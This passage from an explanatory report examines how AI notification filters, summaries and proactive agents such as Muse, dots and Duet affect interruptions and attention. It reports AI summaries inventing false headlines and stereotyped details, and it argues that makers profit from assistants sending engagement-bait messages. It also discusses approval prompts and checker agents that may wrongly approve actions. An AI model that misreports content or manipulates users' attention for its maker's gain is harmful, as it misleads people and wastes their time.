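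Precision also remained modest in some cases. Without the controller, the model Qwen3-8B offered help almost indiscriminately, and only 15% of its suggestions were right. The controller raised this to 57%, so more than four in ten were still wrong. Another AI model judged the suggestions, so the results don't measure how users would have felt about them.

Timing matters more in a group because a single message can interrupt everyone. In *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026), participants in group chats judge the timing of an AI contribution. The content stays the same, so a good message can't make up for bad timing. Earlier benchmarks usually allowed only one correct moment for the AI to speak, often in artificial conversations.

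### Programmers and writers

Studies of programming tools provide better evidence that timing affects users. Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) summarise two of them in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*. In a study with 65 participants, 90% preferred a coding assistant that adapted to what the programmer was doing, compared with 47% for one that was always present. In the other, a two-month study, a system learned from programmers' reactions how long to wait before suggesting code. The share of suggestions they accepted rose from 4.9% to 18.6%, and wasted calls to the AI model fell by 75%.

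A higher acceptance rate doesn't necessarily mean programmers got more help, since showing fewer suggestions can also raise it. If every rejected suggestion counts as a wasted call, the figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but saw roughly 70% fewer. That would still be a clear improvement, because they would get about the same help with far fewer interruptions.

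Commercial tools don't yet appear to judge whether an interruption is worth it. Bui and Evangelopoulos examined public information about five coding agents, including Cursor Automations and Claude Code Routines. Several could start work on a schedule or in response to an event, but none of the documentation described calculating how disruptive an interruption would be or deliberately staying silent. However, companies may not publish everything their products do.

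Another approach is to let users decide in advance when software should interrupt. For *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Chao Zhang and colleagues at Cornell and Google DeepMind gave 16 people a writing tool for a week. Users created AI "partners" and chose each one's role and when it should step in. The partners worked best when their suggestions fitted the context and the writer's current goal, and left the writer in control.

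The study was too small and short to show whether the partners improved anyone's writing. But setting them up became a form of planning, because participants had to think ahead about what help they would want and when. Software has less to infer when people specify these preferences, although Lai's results suggest that people will sometimes choose wrongly and need an easy way to change their settings.

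## Do AI filters and summaries lighten the load?

Phones now come with AI that can rank notifications, silence some, group related ones, and condense long messages into a line or two. Summaries may save reading time, but they don't reduce interruptions unless the phone also makes fewer sounds. Surveys of what people want from these features are easier to find than evidence of their effects. In describing their own versions, neither Apple nor Google cites a trial that measured attention or wellbeing.

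### Between arrival and display

A filter has to work quickly to prevent an interruption. In the published source code of AICP, a modified version of Android, the operating system first passes each new notification to an assistant service, which can change how notifications appear. The service has 200 milliseconds to silence or block the notification, and the system ignores any response that comes later. The service can still move the notification down the list or remove it afterwards, but by then the phone may already have made a sound.

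A fifth of a second is very little time for a language model to write a summary, so the decision to silence an alert probably comes before the summary. This fits Google's help page *Use AI to manage your notifications*, which says that Pixel phones write summaries only after the screen has been off for a moment, not while someone is using the phone.

*Stay organized and express yourself with Android 16's new updates* (Brooks, 2025) describes two features that Google announced together, its summaries and a "notification organizer" that groups and silences promotions, news and other low-priority alerts. According to Android Authority, the organizer sorts each notification by its content, not by the app that sent it. It could therefore silence a shop's promotions and let its delivery updates through, even if the developer put both in the same channel. The organizer is on by default for promotions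 and news, while summaries, which cover only messaging apps, are off until the owner turns them on.

Apple's *iPhone User Guide* describes three features in iOS 27, the current iPhone software. Summaries condense long or stacked notifications. Priority notifications move to the top of the stack. A Focus mode called Reduce Interruptions silences notifications that its AI model rates as less important. It is the only one of the three that makes the phone quieter. The owner's rules override the model, so people and apps they have specifically allowed always get through.

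### What people want summarised

*From Overwhelmed to Overview* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes NotiSummary, an Android app that researchers at National Yang Ming Chiao Tung University in Taiwan built to learn what people want from summaries. The app sent a person's waiting notifications to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, with an instruction to summarise them briefly. People could rewrite the instruction, leave out certain apps, or schedule summaries.

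Of the 79 adults whose use the researchers analysed, 72% stopped using the summary app within three days, and the median user received two summaries. One likely reason is that there was often little to summarise. More than a third of the summaries that the early leavers requested manually covered five notifications or fewer. People also had to open a separate app to read the summaries, so a feature built into the phone might do better. The 22 people who stayed longer asked for a summary 41% of the times they opened the app.

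Chen and colleagues then interviewed 20 people who had used the app for at least a week. The interviewees found summaries most useful when notifications had piled up, such as after an afternoon away from the phone. They wanted deadlines and unfinished tasks to stand out, along with news that affected them personally or that everyone would want to know.

The amount of detail they wanted depended on what they could already guess. For a routine invoice, they only needed to know that it had arrived. For an unfamiliar email, they wanted a sentence to help them decide whether to open it, and for a long work email, they wanted the task and the deadline. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the topic but left out the fact. For a notification that a city felt like 30 degrees, the summary mentioned the city's "feels-like temperature" without the number.

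People also preferred to keep some notifications separate. Some said they would read messages individually if only a few were waiting. Others preferred a count, such as "four stock market updates", to a sentence that combined unrelated details. A count can be informative, since 20 messages from one person in ten minutes may mean the sender is upset.

Conversations between friends caused more serious mistakes. When one participant's friend joked about feeling old and unable to keep up, the summary described a discussion of tourism and ageing. Friends also leave out names when everyone knows who they mean, which can lead a model to attribute a story to the wrong person. Models newer than GPT-3.5 should make fewer of these mistakes, but even a very good model will struggle if it sees only the latest message.

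In a second study from the same university, Hsu and colleagues followed the interviews about notification problems with five workshops, each about five hours long, in which a total of 22 people sketched the system they would like. Participants wanted the main point first and the details only on request. One wanted messages from a phone company to state at the start whether they were promotions or warnings about a bill. Participants hoped the software would learn from what they swiped away but worried it would draw the wrong conclusions, so they also wanted simple buttons to correct it.

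One participant sketched a "frosted glass" screen, which would show that a work message had arrived after hours but hide the text until she was ready. This would spare her from wondering whether anyone had written and from reading about a problem at ten in the evening.

These two studies are good sources of ideas but weak evidence about what most people want. Both relied mainly on younger people in Taiwan. Of the 79 app users, 68 were men, while most of the workshop participants were women. Hsu and colleagues didn't build or test the designs, and neither study measured attention or wellbeing.

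### False headlines under a news logo

Apple's notification summaries drew much more criticism for misreporting the news than for mangling group chats. In December 2024, some iPhone users received a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The summary carried the BBC's logo, as if the BBC had written it, and the BBC complained to Apple.

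Other mistakes soon came to light. Willison (2024) describes how a *New York Times* headline about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, became "Netanyahu arrested". Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false claims, which appeared under the BBC's logo: that Luke Littler had won the world darts final, before the match took place, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay.

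Headlines are difficult for this kind of software because they are already summaries, so shortening one further can easily remove the word that makes it true, such as "warrant". Willison understood that Apple used a model with about three billion parameters, small enough to run on the phone. That keeps messages private, but small models generally make more mistakes than large ones.

Apple took until January 2025 to respond, and at first promised only to make clearer that AI had written the summaries. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that this brought more criticism, and Apple then suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that the same update put the remaining summaries in italics and added a warning about errors to the settings.

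News summaries returned later in 2025 with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* reports that this time Apple asked people whether they wanted the summaries and labelled each one as written by Apple Intelligence. Apple also warned them in red that summaries may change a headline's meaning, and told them to verify the information. Anyone who does so has to open the original article, so the summary saves them no time. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports that strange news summaries appeared again during testing.

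AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested Apple's model more systematically. The nonprofit gave it 900 descriptions of social situations that left some detail open, and in 15% of cases the summary invented a connection to fill the gap. Most of these connections matched a stereotype. A Google model about a third of the size invented connections in only 6% of cases, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

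According to AppleInsider, the 15% comes from texts that the researchers made ambiguous on purpose and ran through Apple's developer tools instead of through notifications on a phone. It is therefore not an error rate for everyday notifications. The test also came before iOS 27, which has newer models. Lane (2026) calls these a real step up in *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, but that is a blog post for a company that sells notification software. So it is unclear how often summaries on today's iPhones are wrong.

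### One mistake a day

AI can hide important information by silencing a notification or leaving the important part out of its summary. It can also show false information, as Apple's summaries did. People may not discover a hidden message until it is too late to act on it. They can catch a false summary by opening the original, but summaries save time only when people don't do this, so errors are most likely to go unnoticed when people use the feature as intended.

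If someone receives 100 alerts a day, a filter that handles 99% of them correctly will still make about one mistake a day, or 365 a year. If the mistakes are independent, only about 37% of days will pass without one.

But the harm depends on which alerts the filter gets wrong. Suppose that 5 of the 100 alerts matter and the other 95 don't. The table compares four imaginary filters:

| Filter | Important alerts hidden per day | Unimportant alerts shown per day | Accuracy | Important alerts hidden per year |
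|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silences everything | 5 | 0 | 95% | 1,825 |
| Strict | 0.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 292 |
| Equally accurate on both kinds | 0.05 | 0.95 | 99% | 18 |
| Cautious | 0.01 | 10 | 90% | 4 |

The strict filter is as accurate overall as the one below it but hides 16 times as many important alerts. The cautious filter is the least accurate, but many people would probably prefer it because it still cuts alerts from 100 a day to about 15 and hides an important one only about once every three months. When a company advertises its filter's accuracy without separating the two kinds of mistake, people learn very little about whether they can rely on it.

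Horvitz's threshold for unrequested help also applies to message filters. If hiding an important message does 99 times as much harm as showing a useless one, the filter should show every message with more than a 1% chance of being important. The more messages it can confidently place below 1%, the more useful it is. Advertising is often easy to recognise, but a short text from an unknown number is harder to judge because it could be from a scammer or from a child using a friend's phone.

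### Checking what the filter hid

A filter that people don't trust could leave them worse off than no filter. Someone who opens the notification drawer every half hour to see what the phone has silenced has replaced alerts with their own checks, like Hsu's interviewee who kept opening a muted app.

This risk is plausible, but none of these studies measured how often AI filtering leads to it. In the Indian batching trial, receiving no notifications made people significantly more anxious, but receiving them in three batches a day did not. A filter that silences notifications and then delivers them all at 6pm may therefore cause less worry than one that leaves people to check for them.

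Letting people see what the filter has done should also help. Several of Chen's participants wanted an archive of old notifications, because they often swiped one away and regretted it later. Lists of people who can always get through would reduce the worry further, since most people can name in advance the few whose messages they must not miss.

People can also trust a filter too much. One of Chen's participants used to delete large piles of notifications unread, and liked reading a summary before clearing them. For her, even an imperfect summary was an improvement. Someone who used to read every message would take a new risk by clearing notifications after reading only a summary.

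### More alerts, better focus

The clearest measurements of focus come from a study of an assistant that adds notifications instead of filtering them. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested the assistant on 22 computer users for three weeks. Before starting work, each person typed their goal and answered a couple of questions to make it more specific. Every two seconds, a language model compared the goal with what was on the screen. If the person strayed, the assistant sent a polite reminder, and when they returned to the task, it could send praise.

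Each participant also spent a week with an app that displayed their stated intention but took no account of what they were doing, and a week with one that only logged their activity. At the end of each week, they rated their experience:

| Average rating | AI assistant | Simple reminder | Logging only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused immersion (higher means more absorbed in the task) | 3.74 | 3.34 | 2.90 |
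| Support for intentions (1 to 5) | 3.75 | 3.56 | 2.75 |
| Freedom from disruption (1 to 5) | 3.09 | 3.91 | 3.91 |

People felt more absorbed in their work with the assistant, but they also felt more disrupted. In interviews, 41% complained that it broke their flow or added to their load. Both can be true because a reminder can be annoying and still end ten minutes of aimless browsing. The model classified people as off task 10.4% of the time with the assistant and 16.6% with the simple reminder, a difference of almost four minutes in every hour. If that estimate is right, a few seconds of annoyance could be well worth it.

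The advantage over the simple reminder is uncertain, however, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in immersion ran from −0.08 to 0.88, which includes zero. Immersion was clearly higher than with logging alone, but much of that gain may have come from writing down an intention, which the simple reminder also required. The participants knew which app they were using, and a language model judged who was off task. It could have misclassified useful work as distraction, or the reverse. In a separate test on recorded computer sessions, the assistant's detector was right 88% of the time.

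Choi's trial shows that an AI system can interrupt people and still leave them feeling more focused, at least for a week. It provides no evidence about filtering, because the assistant left all other notifications alone. A trial of filters could use the same design. Each person could spend some weeks with an AI filter, some with simple rules they had set themselves, and some with neither, while researchers logged how often they checked their phones unprompted and which important messages they missed. The comparison with simple rules matters because muting a few shopping apps might provide most of the benefit without any AI.

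### How senders adapt

Pushwoosh, which sells notification software, tells customers that many people on iOS 27 will read only Apple's AI summary of a message. It advises customers to put a concrete fact in the first five or six words, as in "Your $15 reward expires tonight at midnight," and to drop phrases such as "We're thrilled to share." Much of this advice would also help recipients, because they can dismiss a message faster when it states its purpose immediately.

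The model message also shows how a sender could exploit a filter. If a filter favours deadlines, companies benefit from creating them, and a shop can make any discount expire at midnight. Users' own preferences may encourage this. One of Chen's participants wanted ordinary advertisements in a less urgent summary, but offers lasting only three hours in the important one. Pushwoosh tells customers to reserve Apple's "time sensitive" label for urgent messages, since people can turn the label off for an app that overuses it. The blog post is evidence of what vendors recommend, but it doesn't show whether senders follow the advice.

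Companies also use AI to write the notifications. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) describes experiments in which a social network tried to make notifications more engaging by having a GPT model write a three- or four-word subject line and a short summary of a post, instead of using the post's opening words. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) cites an online shopping system whose AI-written messages were 15% shorter than its templates and had a 12.5% higher click rate. The messages were also more specific, so their length may not explain the higher click rate.

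A higher click rate could lead companies to send more notifications, because some alerts that would have lost money would become profitable. In the earlier example, sending an alert to a million people cost almost nothing, but the company lost $500 because some people turned its alerts off. At 5 cents per open, an alert that only 0.95% of people would open would earn $475, so it would not be worth sending. If AI-written text raised opens by 12.5%, the same alert would earn about $534 and become worth sending.

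Filters may do little to discourage companies from sending alerts. If a filter silences an alert for nine people out of ten, the company loses about 90% of the opens, but about 90% fewer people get annoyed and turn its alerts off. An alert that was profitable before would still be profitable, but less so. The company might send more alerts to make up for the lost opens, because people rarely block an app they no longer notice.

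Pushwoosh predicts the opposite. It argues that Apple's filter penalises apps for sending too much, and describes one that kept sending more until iPhones began to treat its promotions as interruptions and its results fell. This is one anecdote from a company that sells tools for targeting messages more precisely. The prediction could still prove right if filters start to hold back everything from senders who waste people's time, including their better messages. Airship reports that the heaviest senders sent even more over the past year, but this doesn't settle the question because AI-written text, filters or ordinary competition could have caused the increase.

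## How much do assistants that act for a user interrupt that user?

Filters and summaries still leave people to do whatever work a message requires. Since September 2026, several companies have launched proactive assistants that can do some of that work, such as preparing an invoice or moving a meeting. Every task an assistant finishes alone could spare its user several alerts. But these assistants also send their own messages to ask permission, check a detail, report progress or suggest something new.

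### Muse, dots, Duet and Instinct

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) describes an earlier feature that did research and sent users updates without being asked, based on their chats and on apps such as their calendar. The new assistants can also send emails and spend money.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp, and it runs on a separate computer in Meta's cloud. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it works across a person's connected apps, continues after they close it, and contacts them when something changes or it needs approval. It asks before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. It also makes suggestions unprompted, for example by turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list. iClarified (2026) reports that these suggestions appear in an Ideas tab, where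 they don't interrupt the user unless the app also sends an alert.

TechRepublic's *Meta Launches Muse AI Agent to Run Errands, Book Travel, and Shop* reports that users can adjust how proactive Muse is, which lets them reduce its interruptions. They can also disconnect an app, or let Muse read their email without letting it send any.

OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, which it calls "always-on agents" in *Introducing dots*. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach their dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. When idle, a dot reads the connected apps and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. The dot noticed, prepared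 the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved.

At first only people on the more expensive plans could use dots. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper subscription. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that a new activity view shows users what a dot is doing in the background and lets them stop or redirect it.

*Introducing Claude Duet* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an assistant that watches a person's connected apps, sends a brief each morning, and after that messages them "only when something needs your attention". Duet is supposed to work out for itself what can wait. It checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and a separate program screens its actions for steps the user didn't ask for. Anthropic opened a trial version on 21 October, with a waiting list for paying subscribers in the United States.

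Instinct is an assistant made by a startup. *Vibe Check*, Shipper's (2026) review for the publication Every, lists it with Muse and Grok Bots among the agents that dots resemble.

People can also silence any of these apps in their phone's settings, but that may be too crude, because the same app sends both approval requests and dinner ideas, and users can't always silence one without the other. Someone who mutes the whole app may not learn until evening that the assistant stopped work at noon to wait for an answer.

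### Alerts removed and alerts added

Suppose that arranging a meeting by email takes six incoming messages, and each sets off an alert. An assistant that handles the exchange might alert the user only twice, once to ask whether Thursday works and once to confirm the booking. The user would then get two alerts instead of six if alerts for the emails are turned off, but eight if they are still on.

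An assistant can read a person's messages without stopping the alerts for them. Reynar reports that dots do their background research with read-only tools, which can look at an inbox but can't change anything in it. The assistant therefore reduces interruptions only if people trust it enough to mute the original apps. Those who don't will get alerts from both the apps and the assistant.

Some of an assistant's alerts add to a user's interruptions without replacing other notifications. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example in which a dot finds that a TV its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks whether the shop matches prices, and starts a refund request if the user approves. No shop would have sent that alert, and almost anyone would be glad of it. It is clearly worth sending by the expected-value rule that Horvitz and colleagues proposed in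 1999, but an assistant that watches for savings will also find many of only $3, which may not justify an interruption.

Progress reports are the easiest interruptions to cut because they don't need an answer. An assistant can put them in an activity view or save them for a daily brief. Duet's morning brief is a form of batching, which had the best results in the trials of ordinary notifications. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, shows a sample brief for the owner of a small chain of cafés. Of the 41 items on one new café's opening checklist, 33 are done or on track, Duet is watching seven, and one needs the owner that day. The sample is advertising and doesn't measure how often Duet interrupts people, but it shows how an assistant could reduce dozens of possible alerts to a single decision.

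The item that needs the owner is a $640 health permit fee, and the payment request expires in eight minutes. In the sample, the owner is already talking to Duet, so the deadline causes no problem. An owner who was driving would miss it. An assistant can't hold such a request for the next morning's brief, so short deadlines reduce the benefit of batching.

An assistant can also move interruptions from its user to other people. OpenAI suggests that a dot could help the organiser of a volunteer event rearrange shifts after spotting a conflict. The organiser may get only one alert, but every volunteer whose shift changes must be told. If assistants make such messages easier to send, people may receive more of them from other people's assistants, even if their own assistant rarely interrupts them.

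### Fewer approvals, less control

An approval request lets the user catch a mistake before it does any damage. Without one, the assistant interrupts less, but it could send the wrong file to a client.

However, asking more often gives people more control only if they read the requests. AI Guild Blue's *Your Agent's Approve Button Is Training Users to Stop Reading* (2026) argues that people who see the same prompt again and again soon click without reading it. This is a design consultancy's opinion, though a plausible one. The consultancy recommends treating actions differently according to how much is at stake and whether the user can reverse them:

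| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | Act, and let the user undo it | Follow a rule set in advance |
| High stakes | Act, and list it in a digest to read later | Ask the user to decide |

Suppose an assistant takes 20 actions a day, and four of them are important and hard to undo. If it asks about all 20 and the user reads only one request in four, the user will on average check one of the four important actions. If it asks only about those four and the user reads every request, the user will check all four and have more control, despite getting 80% fewer requests.

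The scheme works only if the assistant can tell which actions matter. A two-line email to a customer may be routine or may accept a bad contract. Simple rules are more predictable but also have gaps. If an assistant can make any payment under $20 without asking, 50 payments could cost its user almost $1,000.

Another way to reduce approval requests is to have software check the assistant. Muse has a second agent, Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does before it reaches the internet and asks the user for permission when needed. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* reports that Sentinel distinguishes between reading and writing, which makes sense because reading tasks, such as looking up train times, rarely need approval. Duet's screening program does a similar job. Such checks can remove many interruptions, but users then depend on the decisions of two programs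 and may never learn about actions that the checking program wrongly approved.

### What a question costs

Assistants also ask questions because they don't know what the user wants. In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues from Columbia University and Oracle tested what happens when an assistant may ask only a few questions. They also devised a way to score how much each question demands of the person answering.

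Researchers tested eight language models, including GPT-6 Astra, which powers dots, on 382 tasks in four areas of customer service: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another language model played the customer. It began with a vague request, such as "Find me milks & creams", and revealed details like the package size and price limit only when the assistant asked. With no limit on questions, assistants asked an average of 2.84 per task.

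An interruption budget is a cap on how many optional questions an assistant may ask its user during a task. When it runs out, the assistant must proceed with what it knows and sensible defaults. The cap covers clarifying questions, unnecessary confirmations and suggestions that call for a reply. It doesn't cover exchanges that the company's rules require, such as identity checks on customers or mandatory confirmations. An assistant like Muse could therefore stay within a two-question budget and still ask for approval before each of ten emails.

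The other measure is the user-attention cost, which charges for every question and charges more for questions that are hard to read or need not have been asked. The cost of one question is

1 + (1 − *r* ÷ 20) + (1 − *v* ÷ 10)

Here *r* is how readable the question is, from 0 to 20, and *v* is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. *v* is high only if the task requires the answer, the user can supply it, and the assistant can't find it in the conversation or look it up. Each question adds a penalty of between 1 and 3 units to the task's total.

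If a customer with only one order asks to return it and the assistant asks which order they mean, the question is easy to read (*r* = 16) but nearly pointless (*v* = 1), so its burden is 1 + 0.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. Asking whether the customer would accept the same shoes in blue is more useful, because only the customer can answer. With *r* = 18 and *v* = 9, that question's burden is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. A simple count would treat the two questions as equal, although the first question's burden is 75% higher.

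A language model assigned the scores, so Zhang and colleagues checked them against human judgment. Two professional annotators compared 60 pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher cost more tiring 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The value score alone agreed with the annotators almost as often, at 73.6%, while the number of words in the questions agreed only 56.7% of the time, which suggests that people mind needless questions much more than long ones.

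These figures are imprecise because they come from only 60 pairs. When the annotators judged just the questions instead of the whole conversation, agreement was 71.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 59% to 83%.

### What happens under a budget

Small budgets cut the attention cost a great deal. The table shows averages over all eight models. The reward is a score from 0 to 100 for how well the assistant did the task, and the figures for an assistant that asks nothing are estimates from the other results:

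| Questions allowed | Change in attention cost | Task reward | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | – | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Three | −36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| Two | −52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| One | −73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| None | −100% | about 35.5 | about 72% | 0% |

An assistant that asks nothing already keeps about 72% of the reward, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and one that asks a single question keeps 86%. A fairer measure is how much of the benefit of asking remains, and a single question preserves only about half of it.

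The assistant's first question to the user is the most useful. Judging by the figures in the table, it added about 5.7 points of reward per unit of attention required, and the second added about 3.3. Questions after the third added only 1.8.

Whether a limit on questions is worthwhile depends on the task. Across the three GPT models with reported question counts, a limit of three questions cut the average from 3.12 per task to 2.14 and the reward from 58.9 to 56.2. Across 100 tasks, a user would answer about 98 fewer questions, but the assistant's performance would drop by the equivalent of nearly three complete failures. Many people would accept that when ordering groceries but not when booking flights.

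Instructing the assistants to ask sparingly was much less effective, reducing demands on the user's attention by only 16%. The researchers also tried a rule similar to Horvitz's, under which the assistant asked only when it expected to learn enough from the answer. This didn't reduce the demands at all, apparently because the assistants were poor at estimating what they would learn. Their estimates didn't correlate with the value scores.

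Assistants can also choose their questions better. In another version of the experiment, before asking a question, the model checked it against a memory of everything the user had said and what the assistant had looked up. It could then ask the question, replace it with a better one, or drop it. At the same budgets, this reduced the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% and lowered the reward by less than a point. The check removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the memory, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

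In the shopping tasks, the memory check sometimes treated options listed on a product page as things the shopper had asked for. An assistant with that flaw would interrupt less because it would wrongly treat its questions as already answered.

Asking too little was the bigger problem in shopping. The shoppers had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and even assistants with no limit on questions discovered only 31% of them, so an assistant that rarely interrupts may buy the wrong product.

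The models also differed in how efficiently they asked questions. On the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions on average and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. Under the researchers' illustrative trade-off, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one. The results are encouraging for dots, which use Astra, and suggest that better models may interrupt users less without any loss of quality.

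### Simulated users are never busy

The customers in these tests answered every question immediately. They were never in a meeting, never forgot what the task was about, and never gave up in annoyance. The cost formula doesn't include timing, so a question asked during difficult work counts the same as one asked on the bus. The annotators judged how tiring the questions looked in finished conversations, without being interrupted themselves.

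The results also depended on how much the simulated customers volunteered. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Astra and a budget of one question, adding the memory check raised the reward by 11.7 points when customers gave only the details the assistant asked for, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. Budgets reduced the demands on customers' attention in both cases, but nobody knows which kind of customer is closer to real people. Someone who has used the same assistant for months may explain very little because they expect it to remember.

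Question limits also worked less well outside customer service. In research tasks, where the assistant had to identify something from clues that the user remembered, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16% and lowered the reward by 3.1 points. Users had up to 20 clues and revealed them one at a time, so most questions were useful.

The study is good evidence that current assistants ask many questions of little benefit. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to daily life, and a trial with real users could easily find that a different budget works best.

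### What reviewers noticed

Published accounts of living with these assistants are conflicting anecdotes from technology writers, some of whom had used the assistants for only a few days.

Shipper tested dots for a few days before the launch and had "frequent issues with permissions and dropped messages". Shipper and the dot were also confused about where the dot should be working. A permission that doesn't work is especially irritating because the user has answered the request and still has to fix the problem. Shipper still found the dot useful for filtering emails and Slack requests without having to open the inbox. Once, while Shipper was changing a flight, the dot warned that the new time clashed with a meeting request Shipper hadn't read.

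In *OpenAI's Dots*, a review for the Apple news site MacStories, Voorhees (2026) describes a much better experience with permissions. A new dot has no access to the user's other tools and asks for each one when a task first requires it. Voorhees writes that these requests "felt natural" and didn't seem like annoying interruptions.

The two reviews may both be right, since Voorhees was describing well-timed requests during setup and Shipper was describing faults in an early version. Neither review is much evidence about long-term use. Requests for access should become rarer as the user connects more apps, but an assistant that asks before sending each email will keep asking.

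Ortiz had long been sceptical of AI agents and set up a dot on a whim. Without further instructions, it began sending notifications about things it had found, and Ortiz was "honestly amazed". This shows that at least some people welcome unprompted messages. But an assistant may be most useful in its first weeks, when it can find old mistakes such as forgotten invoices and overpriced bills. Once it has dealt with those, it will have to send fewer suggestions or worse ones.

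Impressions like these can't show whether people end up with more interruptions or fewer. To find out, researchers would have to count all the alerts on people's phones, including those from the apps the assistant is supposed to handle, for several weeks before and after people start using it. They would also have to count how often people check on the assistant unprompted.

### Several agents at once

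Limiting how many questions an assistant can ask per task doesn't limit the daily total. Someone who gives an assistant 15 tasks a day, with a limit of two questions each, could still face 30 questions. Using more than one assistant adds to the total.

For now, each person can have only one dot. Voorhees found this limiting because every topic ended up in one long conversation that the search function didn't cover. To reduce clutter, Voorhees moved large projects into separate threads and left the dot to manage them. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* that OpenAI plans to let people control several dots soon. People can also combine assistants from different companies, perhaps using Muse at home and a dot at work.

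If each agent sends five messages at random times over a 16-hour day, a user with one agent has about a 73% chance of getting no messages in a given hour. With four agents, that chance falls to about 29%, even though five messages a day from each doesn't seem like many.

Several agents may also report the same thing. If three of them watch the same inbox, all three could warn their user about a cancelled flight, and one might rebook the flight while another is still asking whether to do so. Agents can also create work for one another, for example when one sends an email and another flags the reply as urgent. Each may ask the user the same questions about seat preferences or spending limits, because assistants from different companies don't normally share answers.

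Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a shared memory would help with repeated questions, although the memory in their study lasted for only one task. Sharing a memory between companies would give each of them more personal information.

Voorhees wants one head dot to coordinate the others. It could collect questions from every agent, merge duplicates, apply a single daily limit and deliver most of the remaining questions at set times. It would do the same job as a notification filter and would need to be at least as reliable. If it mistakenly held back an urgent question, the agent that asked it would keep waiting, and the user would not know anything was wrong.

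## Do AI assistants create new pressure to engage?

Users can often limit how much an assistant contacts them, but its maker chooses the default settings and has a commercial reason to favor frequent contact. In *Profoundly Proactive* (2026), the investor and blogger M.G. Siegler argues that unprompted messages are the key to making this generation of assistants succeed. Many people don't know what to ask an assistant that can do almost anything. Others try one task that a friend recommended and then stop using it. A message from the assistant gives the first group somewhere to begin and the second a reason to come back.

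Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gives much the same reason for Muse's suggestions. He said of AI that "a lot of people don't know what to do with it", according to Social Media Today.

Siegler also warns that people will turn off an assistant that annoys them with too many messages, and that "creepy" messages, which reveal how much it knows about them, will drive them away. In early testing, Siegler thought Muse and dots both struck a good balance.

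This is an informed opinion, but the evidence behind it is thin. Siegler notes that Muse was still at the top of Apple's App Store six weeks after its launch. That ranking mostly reflects new downloads, so it can't show whether people kept using Muse. Meta can also promote Muse to billions of users of its other apps. Siegler was more cautious twelve days earlier in *The AI Assistant Wars* (2026), where he wrote that proactive messages should get people to try an assistant, but that people will stay only if it remains useful.

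### When a message helps both sides

Companies track retention, the share of people who still use a product weeks or months after they start. A good unprompted message can improve retention by helping the user. Suppose an assistant notifies a user that their car insurance is about to renew at a higher price. The user might save $200, and the assistant's maker gets a visit from someone who hadn't opened the app for two weeks.

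Retention figures rise just as much when a message is tempting but useless as when it is useful. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) reproduces a promotional picture in which Muse mentions that Halloween is coming up and offers to order costumes. A parent who had forgotten might be grateful, but for someone with no Halloween plans, the message mainly draws attention to Muse.

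The maker of an AI assistant can profit from suggestions that leave its users worse off overall. Suppose a suggestion is worth 50 cents to one user in ten and wastes 10 cents' worth of attention for each of the other nine. Together, the ten users lose 40 cents. If the suggestion also makes each of them half a percentage point more likely to pay $20 for another month, the maker gains $1 on average. A maker that cares only about revenue should therefore send it, even though one that cares about its users' time shouldn't.

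An assistant's maker has a reason to avoid sending messages that would make people quit, but this protects people only partly. An assistant can waste a lot of someone's time before they go to the trouble of disconnecting their email and calendar. People also become less likely to leave once an assistant has learned their habits, because a new one would have to learn them from scratch.

### Advertising, subscriptions and commissions

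The strength of this pressure depends partly on how the assistant's maker earns money. Advertising gives the most direct reason to prolong use, because each extra conversation is another chance to show an ad. According to OpenAI, advertisers in ChatGPT can pay each time an ad appears or each time someone clicks it. The system chooses ads to suit the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, can also draw on their wider use of ChatGPT.

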